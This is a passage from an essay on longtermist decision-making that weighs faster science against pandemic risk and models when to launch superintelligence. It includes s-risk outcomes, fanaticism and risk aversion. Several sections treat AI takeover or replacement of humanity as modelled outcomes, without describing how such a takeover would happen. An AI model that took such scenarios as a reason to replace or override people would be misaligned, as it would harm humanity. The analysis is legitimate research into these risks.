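Many people would expect the future to be worth more than 95 years like the present, but fewer would be confident of 19,000. Clancy mentions that the economist Tyler Cowen expects about 10 billion people to live on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. On that view, the experts' forecasts are a reason to worry about faster science, but the superforecasters' probably aren't. If everyone were ten times as rich, each year would be worth about 2.2 times as much, and the 19,000-year threshold would fall below 9,000.

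The case for a pause also depends on how heavily one discounts the future. Suppose life after the present era has a constant population and 1% income growth. At a discount rate of 1.1% a year, which American government guidance from 2023 used for its longest-run recommendations, that future is worth about 130 years of present welfare. On the experts' forecast, this is enough to favour a pause in the realistic version but not in the simple one. At 0.2%, the future is worth about 1,750 years, which favours a pause in both versions. On the superforecasters' forecast, even the realistic version favours a pause only if the rate is below about 0.05%.

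Newberry's estimate for a humanity that never leaves Earth is equivalent to more than a million years of welfare at the present level. Anyone who counts all of that welfare should favour the pause in science on either group's forecast, even with the superforecasters' low estimates of the risk.

### Which forecasts to believe

Clancy thinks there is about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, for three reasons. One is that the people who were best at predicting other participants' answers, and so perhaps understood the opposing arguments best, gave lower risks. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted best put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, and the fifth who predicted worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

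He also suspects that some participants were pessimists in general. The third who worried most about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid or supervolcano would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the third who worried least gave 0.01%, even though AI seems to have no bearing on such disasters. He argues that a pessimist may well choose a career studying catastrophes, whereas an optimist has no special reason to do well in forecasting tournaments.

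The last reason is the experts' forecasting record, which is limited. In a 2014 project, specialists estimated the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 expected attacks and their lowest to 1.23, and apparently one attack occurred.

Another tournament result counts against the experts. Williams notes that their median forecast was for no biological attacks, by states or anyone else, killing more than 100,000 people by 2050. Yet they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, by the same date. They may have been thinking of accidents or a release by an AI, which the questions about attacks might not have covered, or they may not have considered the two answers together.

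Later evidence supports the superforecasters less than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters on average did no better than a rule that extended current trends. Superforecasters were further off than experts on AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while experts gave 8.6%. There was no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views about extinction.

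The error about AI matters for biology because Clancy expects AI to lower the barriers to misuse. But superforecasters did better in a more recent test closer to his subject. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how novices in a biology trial would perform with help from mid-2025 AI models. The median superforecaster predicted that 16% would succeed, the median virologist predicted 40%, and 5% actually did. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence too.

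The same survey asked for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after participants saw the trial's results. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was also 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI acquired certain abilities.

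Even if the risk is 1.5% a year and each such epidemic kills 10 million people, the expected toll is 150,000 deaths a year, about a seventieth of what would cancel the benefits of science. These newer surveys confirm that deaths alone probably don't outweigh those benefits, but the chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is very weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

The two forecasts of extinction risk differ by a factor of 143, and we have no good way to choose between them. Clancy puts 25% trust in the experts. He also gives a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, so that a pause would come too late, and a 50% chance that faster science would help end the danger. That leaves about a 6% chance (25% × 50% × 50%) that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He declines to weigh this 6% against the value of the future because he distrusts models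 that extrapolate so far beyond experience.

A rough version of that sum shows why the 6% isn't reassuring by itself. With 25% trust in the experts, the average extinction risk is about 0.006% a year, nearly all of it from the experts' forecast, and the break-even value of the future falls from 19,000 years to about 480. Allowing for the chance that a pause comes too late raises it to roughly 1,000, and allowing for the chance that faster science helps raises it to roughly 2,000, or higher if faster science would lower the risk of extinction. So even someone who mostly believes the superforecasters gets a break-even value about a tenth of theirs.

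### Getting through the danger sooner

In Clancy's main model, the perils end only when the whole world changes, but science might end them earlier by producing better vaccines and better ways to detect outbreaks. Aschenbrenner's model, in which richer societies spend more on safety, supports a similar argument for faster economic growth, even though growth increases the danger at first.

Suppose the perils begin after 15 years of science at today's pace and end after 65. If science permanently speeds up by 10%, they begin after 13.6 years and end after 59.1, so they last 45.5 years instead of 50. At the experts' estimate of 0.023% a year, the total risk of extinction falls from about 1.14% to 1.04%. A single extra year of science, by contrast, makes the perils begin and end a year earlier, so they still last 50 years. That removes most of the loss from extinction in the equation above, but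 it doesn't lower the total risk.

A pause could still help if something else, such as AI, was likely to provide the defences anyway, because we would then want the dangerous discoveries to come as late as possible.

Some evidence suggests that science responds to new threats. Funding at the US National Institutes of Health roughly follows deaths from each disease, and its infectious disease institute grew quickly after AIDS appeared and again when the government began to fear bioterrorism. About 5% of scientific papers published after May 2020 concerned Covid-19. The experts' forecasts imply that only about 1 in 25 engineered pandemics during the perils would cause extinction, so humanity would probably survive the first one, which would serve as a warning.

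The tournament's forecasts are also consistent with this. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of an engineered pandemic killing over 1% of people of 0.41% in 2030–2050, falling to 0.13% in the following 50 years. The superforecasters' figure falls only from 0.06% to 0.05%. Neither group said how much of the decline would come from science, and treaties or policing could also explain it.

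He also asks how much science would have to reduce the yearly risk if it can't end the perils. If humanity has a 2% chance each year of leaving the present era, the perils last 50 years on average. One more year of them adds about 2% to humanity's exposure, so science would have to cut each year's risk during the perils by about 2% to make up for starting them a year early. A year of science reduces ordinary mortality by only about 0.26%, which suggests that general progress in medicine isn't nearly enough.

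A more hopeful argument in his appendix is that faster science widens the defenders' lead, because new technology reaches governments and large companies before small groups. If small groups get it T years later and the stock of technologies grows at a rate *g* per year, the defenders always have (1 + g)^T times as many to draw on. With a 20-year delay, that is 1.49 times as many at 2% growth and 1.81 times at 3%.

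This assumes that large organisations work only on defence. The tournament's experts expected observers to suspect about ten countries of having biological weapons programmes by 2050, and superforecasters expected seven. Counting technologies may also mislead, since one successful weapon could matter more than many partial defences.

Clancy concludes that funders should pursue faster science and protection against pandemics as separate goals, give somewhat more weight to faster science, and make exceptions for unusually dangerous fields. That seems sensible if money spent on protection reduces risk much more than slowing science would. But in 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to keep them separate for long.

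## The technology calculation with future generations and outcomes worse than death

Bostrom's 2026 models of when to launch superintelligence include only people now alive and give every year of their lives a positive value. Including future generations changes the best launch date, and including outcomes worse than death can also change whether to launch at all.

### How much delay one percentage point is worth

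Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* at first seems to argue for settling space quickly. The supercluster of galaxies around us has roughly 10¹³ stars. If a computer powered by one star can do 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷, those stars could support 10³⁸ lives at once. Delaying their settlement by one second would then lose about 10²⁹ lives. With ten billion biological people around each star instead, the loss would still be more than 10¹³ lives a second.

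But these losses are tiny compared with the total, because galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the value, while cutting existential risk by one percentage point would gain at least that much. So Bostrom concluded that a one-point reduction is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a 20-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by just two millionths of a percentage point.

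This depends on the future being long. If a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction continued forever, as in Thorstad's model, each year of delay would lose about 0.1% of the future. The next table extends Bostrom's argument to other cases, assuming a delay cuts the risk from launching from 20% to 19%. The last two rows assume that the years before the launch add little value.

| Whose lives count | Longest delay worth accepting |
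|---|---|
| People now alive, dying at 2.5% a year as in Bostrom's 2026 model | 6 months |
| People now alive, dying at today's 0.8% a year | 21 months |
| All generations, with a continuing extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 12 years |
| All generations, over a billion years | 12 million years |

The argument also depends on future lives being good. Bostrom considered this a modest assumption, because people commonly think that present lives are worthwhile, and because a civilisation able to settle galaxies could surely provide decent conditions. But such a civilisation might not choose to provide them, especially for animals or digital minds. If the average future life were bad, delay would itself be a benefit.

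### Launching for humanity's sake

For future generations, the main danger in waiting is that something else may destroy humanity first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that reduces the decision to this trade-off. Superintelligence either secures humanity's whole future or ends it, and the aim is to maximise the chance of success. Let *b* be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and let the risk of launching fall from p₀ at the rate *r*, as before. The chance of success after waiting *t* years is:

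e^(−bt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

Write *p* for the launch risk that remains at that time. Waiting a little longer loses success at the rate b(1 − p), because humanity may die out before launching a system that would have worked. It gains success at the rate rp, because the system becomes safer. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

p = b / (b + r)

If a 50% risk falls by 20% a year, *r* is 0.223. With *b* at 0.1% a year, people should launch when the risk reaches 0.001/0.224, or 0.45%, which takes about 21 years. The formula for people now alive, which has the same form but uses the death rate of individuals instead of humanity's, gave 7.3 years and a 10% risk.

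| Yearly risk while waiting | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (individuals, in Bostrom's 2026 model) | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 1% | 11 years | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 21 years | 0.45% |
| 0.01% | 31 years | 0.045% |
| 0.0001% (Ord's estimate for natural causes) | 52 years | 0.0004% |

Waiting 21 years instead of 7.3 raises humanity's chance of success from about 90% to 97.5%. But it lowers the life expectancy of people now alive from 1,059 years to about 840, because more of them die before the launch. The conflict is smaller at today's death rate of 0.8%, because people now alive would then do best by waiting about 12.5 years.

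Binder's formula doesn't include the size of the future, so as long as the future matters far more than the years before the launch, making it a million times larger doesn't change the result. The speed of safety research matters much more. If the risk fell by only 0.1% a year, the best choice under the formula would be to launch at a 50% risk, even for the sake of future generations.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, doubts that a pause would make AI much safer. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems that appeared. That is a good point about failures people survive, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to fix the problem.

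### If AI takes humanity's place

Barnett's main objection is that Bostrom's 2003 argument suits asteroids better than AI. An AI that killed everyone would presumably survive, build its own civilisation and perhaps settle space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but civilisation would still have a long-term future. He would therefore accept a one-year delay to cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one point.

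Those are also the answers we get by counting only people now alive. (He says that nearly a billion people would die during the ten years. At 170,000 deaths a day, it would be about 620 million.)

However, future generations still count in the calculation if an AI replaces us. Suppose the AI's civilisation is worth a fraction φ of ours. A ten-year delay loses about a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, while reducing the risk of replacement by one percentage point gains 0.01 × (1 − φ) of it. The loss and gain are equal when φ is about one millionth below 1. Bostrom's case for caution therefore applies again if we expect the AI's civilisation to be even slightly worse than ours, but by the same calculation we should let it replace us if we expect it to be slightly better.

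Barnett could reply that nobody can predict the difference, and he does argue that a delay matters in the long run only if its effects are permanent and predictable. This seems to be his stronger argument. It gives us reason to distrust astronomical numbers on either side, and it applies equally to the possibility that the AI's civilisation would be worse than an empty universe.

### Three outcomes instead of two

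In 2017, Sotala and Gloor noted that research on superintelligent AI had mostly treated extinction as the worst case, although civilisations, like individuals, may face fates worse than death. Few if any recent models of the launch decision treat misery as a separate outcome. Bostrom's 2026 formula requires positive quality weights. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a single term for "systemic ruin". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a single catastrophic cost, and its 15% risk estimate is meant to cover both extinction and outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control.

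One could include misery by raising that cost. If 14 of the 15 percentage points are extinction, at a cost of 1, and the remaining point is misery, at a cost of 100, the average cost is 7.6. In the 2026 model, a country should pause once the cost is high enough, so including misery would favour a pause. In the 2025 model, the higher cost would make a planner acting for everyone more cautious, but it wouldn't change competitors' decisions, because they suffer the same ruin whoever deploys first.

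A single term for total risk still can't show whether a policy replaces a risk of extinction with a risk of misery, because the total stays at 15%. Bostrom's 2003 advice to minimise existential risk has the same problem, since both outcomes are existential catastrophes. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the related rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, for the broader reason that many other ways of improving the future may have as much expected value.

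The sums below add a third outcome to Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching. They are an extension of his model, not his own results. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone, and *s* the chance that everyone survives in misery, with a quality weight of −*w*. Both good and miserable lives last 1,400 years, and people live another 40 good years without the technology. Launching raises expected QALYs if:

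(1 − x − s) × 1,400 − s × w × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 and collecting the terms in *s* gives:

s < (1 − x − 40/1,400) / (1 + w)

The denominator is 1 + *w* because each miserable year is bad in itself and also replaces a good one. With a 20% extinction risk, the numerator is 0.8 − 0.029 = 0.771. The limit is then 0.771/2, or about 39%, if *w* is 1, and 0.771/101, or about 0.8%, if *w* is 100.

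| Badness of a miserable year (*w*) | Highest acceptable risk of misery |
|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than being dead) | 77% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% |

The interviews used to set QALY weights can't give a weight below −1, so anyone who relied on them would stop at the 39% row, however terrible the misery was.

Under the same condition, each percentage point of misery risk lowers Bostrom's break-even extinction risk of 97% by 1 + *w* percentage points. With *w* at 100, a 0.1% risk of misery lowers it to 87%, and a 0.5% risk lowers it to 47%. Once the risk of misery exceeds 0.96%, launching is worse than not launching, even if it carries no risk of extinction.

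Bostrom's point that some people might survive misaligned AI raises the tolerable risk only if the survivors would be glad to be alive.

How long the misery lasts matters almost as much as how bad it is. If people in the miserable outcome lived only 40 years, the limit for *w* = 100 would be (0.8 × 1,400 − 40)/(1,400 + 100 × 40), or 20% instead of 0.8%. Such short lives are plausible if the misery damages people's health or they are free to end their lives, but less so if an AI has a reason to keep them alive.

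Counting future generations hardly changes these limits. If the technology makes the future so large that the alternative is negligible by comparison, the 40/1,400 drops out, and the limits become 40% and 0.79%. But *s* must then include misery that begins centuries later or happens to digital minds. Someone might put the risk of misery at 0.1% for people now alive and 2% for everyone who will ever live. With *w* at 100, that person should favour launching for their own sake but oppose it for the sake of everyone who will ever live.

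### Whether waiting or refusing would help

The forum post *Pausing AI is positive expected value* compares launching superintelligence in 2034, with a 50% chance of success, to launching it in 2100, with a 70% chance. Relative to never building it, success is worth $10²⁶ and failure −$10¹⁸. The delay costs $10²⁴, or 1% of the value of success. The expected value is about $5 × 10²⁵ for the early launch and $7 × 10²⁵ for the late one. On these figures, the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success to just over 50.5%.

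The post adds that a risk of vast suffering strengthens the case for waiting. If failure were as bad as success is good, the early launch would have an expected value of zero and the late one would still be worth about $4 × 10²⁵, doubling the gap between them. But this assumes that waiting reduces the risk of vast suffering as well as the risk of extinction. One commenter objected to treating a future without superintelligence as a safe outcome with a value of zero, because civilisation might collapse permanently without it.

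Suppose launching today carries a 50% risk of extinction and a 1% risk of misery, with *w* at 100. In the timing formulas, each percentage point of misery risk counts as much as 101 percentage points of extinction risk. If both risks fall by 20% a year, adding the misery risk lengthens the best delay from 7.3 years to about 12 for people now alive, and from 21 years to 26 in Binder's calculation. If the extinction risk falls but the misery risk stays at 1%, launching is never the better choice in either calculation.

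The world could also become permanently miserable during the wait. A 1 in 50,000 chance of this each year, with misery on as large a scale as a failed launch could cause, would bring Binder's best delay back from 26 years to 21. Such a small chance matters because, after two decades of safety research, the launch itself would carry only about a 0.01% risk of misery.

This could happen in several ways. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require a strong system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism. A recession caused by the pause might make people see politics as a fight over limited resources. A pause could also give more groups time to build advanced AI, which might make conflict and threats between AIs more likely.

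In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) finds it highly uncertain, on almost any impartial set of values, whether any realistic pause would be good overall. He accepts that people can reasonably support one, but thinks it is unlikely to be among the best ways to reduce future suffering. He also criticises the debate's usual division of outcomes into doom and no doom, because humans in control of advanced AI could cause severe suffering too.

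Permanently refusing the technology raises the same question on a longer timescale. For people now alive, the risk of misery without the technology makes little difference to the calculation, because they have only about 40 years left. Even if refusal carried a 1% risk that those years would be as bad as −100, the acceptable risk of misery from launching would rise only from 0.76% to 0.79%.

When future generations are counted, the decision to launch depends on the size of the two futures. If they are equally large, only the difference between the risks matters. Suppose refusal carries a 30% risk of extinction and a 1% risk of misery, and launching carries a 20% risk of extinction. With *w* at 100, reducing the risk of extinction by ten percentage points makes up for only a 0.1-point increase in the risk of misery, so launching is better if its risk of misery is below 1.1%.

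The futures are unlikely to be equally large, though. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that humanity would stagnate forever without advanced AI and would probably never settle other stars. For someone who expects settlement to go well, that would mean losing almost all of the future's value. But a civilisation confined to Earth can't spread misery across a galaxy, so refusing to develop AI probably limits the scale of the worst outcomes, even if it doesn't make misery less likely.

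### When reducing one risk changes the other

In their 2016 paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, some of which are terrible. Buying more tickets raises the chance of the terrible ones too, unless the catastrophe we prevent would itself have led to misery. The change in suffering risk is:

reduction in catastrophe × (chance of misery if humanity stays in control − chance of misery after the catastrophe)

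*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* likewise argues that the value of preventing extinction depends on how humanity would have died out. The next table shows the effect of cutting the probability of each of three catastrophes by ten percentage points. The chances of misery are invented.

| Catastrophe prevented | Misery if humans stay in control | Misery after the catastrophe | Change in suffering risk |
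|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster that ends all life on Earth | 0.5% | 0% | +0.05 points |
| Takeover by an AI that rarely causes suffering | 0.5% | 0.1% | +0.04 points |
| Takeover by an AI that often causes suffering | 0.5% | 2% | −0.15 points |

Prevention can be worthwhile even when it raises the suffering risk. In the first row, if all the other surviving futures are good, survival is worth 1 − 0.005 × (1 + *w*) times as much as a good future. That is about +0.5 if *w* is 100, and negative only if *w* exceeds 199. In the third row, preventing the takeover reduces both risks, so people with very different exchange rates can support it.

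This may explain why *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* rates reducing extinction risk as unlikely to be promising for people who care mainly about preventing suffering, but rates AI alignment as probably good for them, especially with certain precautions. DiGiovanni is less confident about alignment, and thinks solving it is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent suffering risks from AI. An aligned AI would follow human intentions, which may be cruel or careless. Vinding also finds it unclear whether human control of advanced AI is the better outcome for someone focused on suffering.

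The method of preventing extinction can also matter, because it may change the kind of future that survivors get. Althaus and Gloor worry about disaster shelters for this reason, but they think greater global stability would probably improve both the chance of survival and the quality of the future.

Even a small side effect can decide whether prevention does good. Suppose a project lowers the risk of a lifeless Earth from 20% to 19% but also raises the chance of misery among surviving futures, which starts at 0.5%. The project does good on balance if that chance stays below about 1.1% when *w* is 1, or below 0.506% when *w* is 100. An increase from 0.5% to 0.506% would be too small to measure.

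Reducing suffering risk has a more predictable effect on the value of preventing extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that this work makes the average lottery ticket more valuable, whether or not we want to buy more tickets. With *w* at 100, cutting the chance of misery from 0.5% to 0.1% raises the value of survival from 0.5 to 0.9 of a good future, so preventing each percentage point of extinction risk does almost twice as much good. People who work to prevent extinction therefore have a reason to support work on suffering risks. Someone who sets *w* above 199 has no such reason to support extinction prevention until the chance of misery is lower.

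## Tiny probabilities, aversion to risk and deep uncertainty

Some of the results above turn on probabilities too small for anyone to measure, and the larger the future, the smaller the probabilities that matter. Take Newberry's estimate of about 10³⁰ expected future lives. If a donation has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of saving a future of that size, its expected value is:

10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰ lives

That is more than the number of people now alive, even though the donation will almost certainly achieve nothing. Now suppose the donation adds 3 in 10²⁰ to the chance of a happy future and 1 in 10²⁰ to the chance of an equally large miserable one. It does good in expectation only if the exchange rate is below 3. Nobody can estimate either probability, let alone their ratio.

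### Accepting the long shot

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one malaria death for certain or fund research into running minds on positronium, a kind of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the research has the higher expected value.

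Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that any chance of winning a finite prize, however small the chance, is better than a given sure benefit if the prize is large enough. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) extends the definition to losses, so that a tiny chance of a great enough disaster is worse than any given bad outcome.

Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live only once, so we can't repeat such gambles until one succeeds. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if enough of them take such gambles, some will succeed.

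That seems right for a one-in-a-million chance, but not for the chances in these examples. If all 8 billion people took a separate 1 in 10²⁰ gamble, the probability that any of them won would be less than 1 in 10 billion. Wilkinson suggests, however, that the universe may contain infinitely many people making such choices.

### The devil's offers

The better argument for fanaticism is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of winning it by only a thousandth. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket gives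 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 1 in 10²¹.

Each swap looks like a bargain, but the whole series exchanges a certain year for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas show that any rule for ranking gambles must do one of the following:

- It accepts the whole series. They call such rules "reckless", which is nearly the same as fanatical.
- It rejects some swap however much larger the new prize is. They call such rules "timid".
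- It ranks each ticket above the one before but doesn't rank the last above the first, so "better than" is not transitive.

A timid rule could put an upper limit on value. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life are already very close to the limit. A coin toss will give you 10¹⁰ happy years if it lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. You could raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years in exchange for one more second of misery on tails. If value is limited in this way, you should refuse, because the extra years would add less value than the extra second of misery would take away.

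For suffering, the same idea of a limit on value leads to taking extreme risks. If ten billion miserable lives are already close to the worst possible total, a 50% chance of 10⁸⁰ miserable lives counts as only about half as bad as ten billion for certain. This case illustrates why Beckstead and Thomas find limits on badness especially implausible.

Ignoring every probability below some threshold doesn't work well either. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of many slightly different ways those years could go, each of which may fall below the threshold, so the rule could ignore the whole chance. Ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes avoids that problem, but then 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just under the threshold are no better than one life with a probability just over it.

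### Ancient history

Wilkinson adds an argument about scale. Suppose no prize with a one-in-a-billion chance is better than saving one life for certain. If a big enough prize at those odds would still beat some smaller sure benefit, say one a hundredth as valuable, then multiplying both payoffs by 100 makes the long shot lose, even though the choice has the same structure. If there is no such benefit, even a trivial sure gain is at least as good as the long shot, whatever the prize. Then somewhere between certainty and one in a billion there are two almost identical probabilities where any gain at the higher one, however small, is at least as good as any prize at the lower one.

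An upper limit on value also makes our choices depend on events we can't affect. If enough wonderful things happened in distant galaxies long ago, the world may already be near the limit, in which case rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would add almost no value.

Wilkinson's last argument applies even to rules without a limit. Say we prefer one sure life to a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous prize. We are also very unsure how much welfare there was in the Indus Valley civilisation 4,000 years ago, which neither choice affects. If that uncertainty has the right shape and spans about a billion lives, the long shot gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given total of past and future welfare, and a higher chance of reaching some totals. It is very hard to deny that this makes it the better option. So we should choose the long shot now, even though we know we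 would go back to preferring the sure life if historians settled the amount, whatever they found.

But fanatics face a similar problem. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ...), so the total is infinite. Every actual prize is finite, so a fanatic who saw the result would always want to exchange it for another play of the gamble, and would know this before the first toss. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless rule has trouble with gambles of this kind, even if it doesn't use expected values.

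Reckless rules also tend to make infinite prizes matter more than anything else. Our descendants might be nearly sure that infinite value is impossible, and have to choose between building a finite utopia and continuing to look for a way to achieve infinite value. If they followed a reckless rule, they would probably spend almost all their resources on the search, and keep searching as their hopes faded.

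*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) also concludes that we can't fully satisfy our intuitions against fanaticism. These arguments make it difficult to dismiss a calculation just because it involves a small probability. But they assume that we know the probability, and we don't know it for a donation's effect on the next billion years.

### Are suffering risks a Pascal's mugging?

In a "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for $100 and promises to repay an infinite sum tomorrow. If there is any chance that the promise is true, paying has the higher expected value. Work on suffering risks can look similar, since it means spending money now because of strange scenarios with enormous stakes.

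The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* accepts that we might reasonably ignore extremely small probabilities, but denies that the probability of an s-risk is that small. It argues that vast suffering could come about in many ways, so ruling out digital minds, for example, would still leave the possibility of factory farming on a cosmic scale. Cruelty and indifference have already caused mass suffering, and new technology and larger populations could increase it.

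Having many routes to disaster helps this argument only if some of them are reasonably likely. Ten independent routes with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each add up to almost 1%, but ten at one in a trillion each add up to only 1 in 100 billion. The routes also overlap, since several depend on humanity settling space. Factory farming is better evidence because it shows that a rich society can cause suffering on a huge scale without intending to, while no similar precedent supports the mugger's claim.

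A sceptic can still point out that the chance of making a difference is much smaller than the chance of the disaster. Suppose the risk is 1% and one person's career removes a ten-billionth of it. The chance that this career prevents the disaster is one in a trillion. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a billion would therefore choose a different career. But if 10,000 people reason this way, together they give up a one in 100 million chance of preventing the disaster, which is above the threshold. It seems better to apply any threshold to what a group could achieve together, as most of us do when we think about voting.

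### Giving worse outcomes more weight

A person can reject expected value for a more ordinary reason, which is that they don't like risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, asks what would follow if we evaluated humanity's future that way. He uses a rule developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, u₁, and adds each step up to a better one, multiplied by a function R of the probability of doing at least that well:

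u₁ + R(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If R(p) = pᵏ with *k* above 1, worse outcomes get more weight. Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher who can see 49 new species for certain or take a 50% chance of seeing 100. The gamble has an expected value of 50 species, but with *k* = 1.5 it is worth only 0.5^1.5 × 100, or about 35, so she takes the 49, which seems reasonable.

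Pettigrew then considers four futures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life, and the long futures have a population of ten billion for a billion years. The last column shows each outcome's weight when *k* is 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00000003 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 0.985 |
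| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 0.00000015 |

The risk-averse rule gives the miserable future nearly five times as much weight as the happy one, even though the happy one is 100 times as likely. A donation that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the other three probabilities in proportion adds about a billion units of expected value. Under the risk-averse rule, the same donation loses about nine million units, so the rule ranks a slightly higher chance of extinction above a slightly lower one.

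Pettigrew leaves open whether we should accept this. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the moral theory behind the calculation, but it could equally be a reason to reject the decision rule.

Pettigrew finds that the ranking stays the same under large changes in the probability of extinction. It depends much more on the probabilities of the two long futures. When *k* is 1.5, any small chance of the worst outcome has a weight of about 1.5 times its probability. The best outcome has a weight below its probability, and the proportional reduction is far larger when that probability is small. The next table compares his probabilities with those used earlier for a surviving humanity (50% good, 1% bad). It gives the highest exchange rate at which survival is better than extinction, counting only the best and worst futures.

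| Rule | 50% good, 1% miserable | 0.001% good, 0.00001% miserable (Pettigrew) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 50 | 100 |
| Risk-averse, *k* = 1.5 | 24 | 0.2 |
| Risk-averse, *k* = 2 | 13 | 0.0005 |

So if good futures are fairly likely, moderate risk aversion roughly halves the exchange rate at which someone should prefer extinction to survival. For people who weigh happiness and suffering equally, it favours extinction only if a very good future is very unlikely. If such a future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, the good future's probability has to be below about 1 in 10,000 for Pettigrew's ranking to hold at *k* = 1.5.

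Risk aversion of this kind doesn't prevent fanaticism either. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a great good gets a weight of 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 10⁻¹², but a large enough good still makes up for the lower weight. Risk aversion also gives a tiny chance of disaster more weight than it has in an expected value calculation.

### Whose attitude to risk

Pettigrew also argues that people who don't mind risk themselves should be cautious on behalf of others. He imagines a climber leading a roped group of eight towards a summit. If she falls on the next section, everyone will be badly hurt. She can't consult the others, but knows that three of them would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, even though the majority would continue. He argues that most people are averse to risk, and that we should therefore also be cautious when we choose for future generations.

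In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) think the case shows only that we shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also point out that our choices affect who will exist, and therefore what attitudes to risk they will have. Suppose a child you have in your twenties would have a 50% chance of a very happy life and a 50% chance of a very unhappy one, and would hate risk. A different child, whom you could have in your thirties instead, would certainly have a satisfactory life but would love risk. Whichever child you have, if you judge by that child's attitude to risk, you should have had the other one.

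Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that Pettigrew applies the risk function at the wrong stage. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each future and then applies the function to the totals. To respect each person's attitude to risk, we should instead work out how good the gamble is for each person and then combine the results. The two methods can disagree, and the second fails for people who would exist in only some of the futures, because the gamble as a whole has no defined value for them. This is a strong objection to being cautious out of deference to future people's risk aversion, but it doesn't affect someone who is risk-averse themselves.

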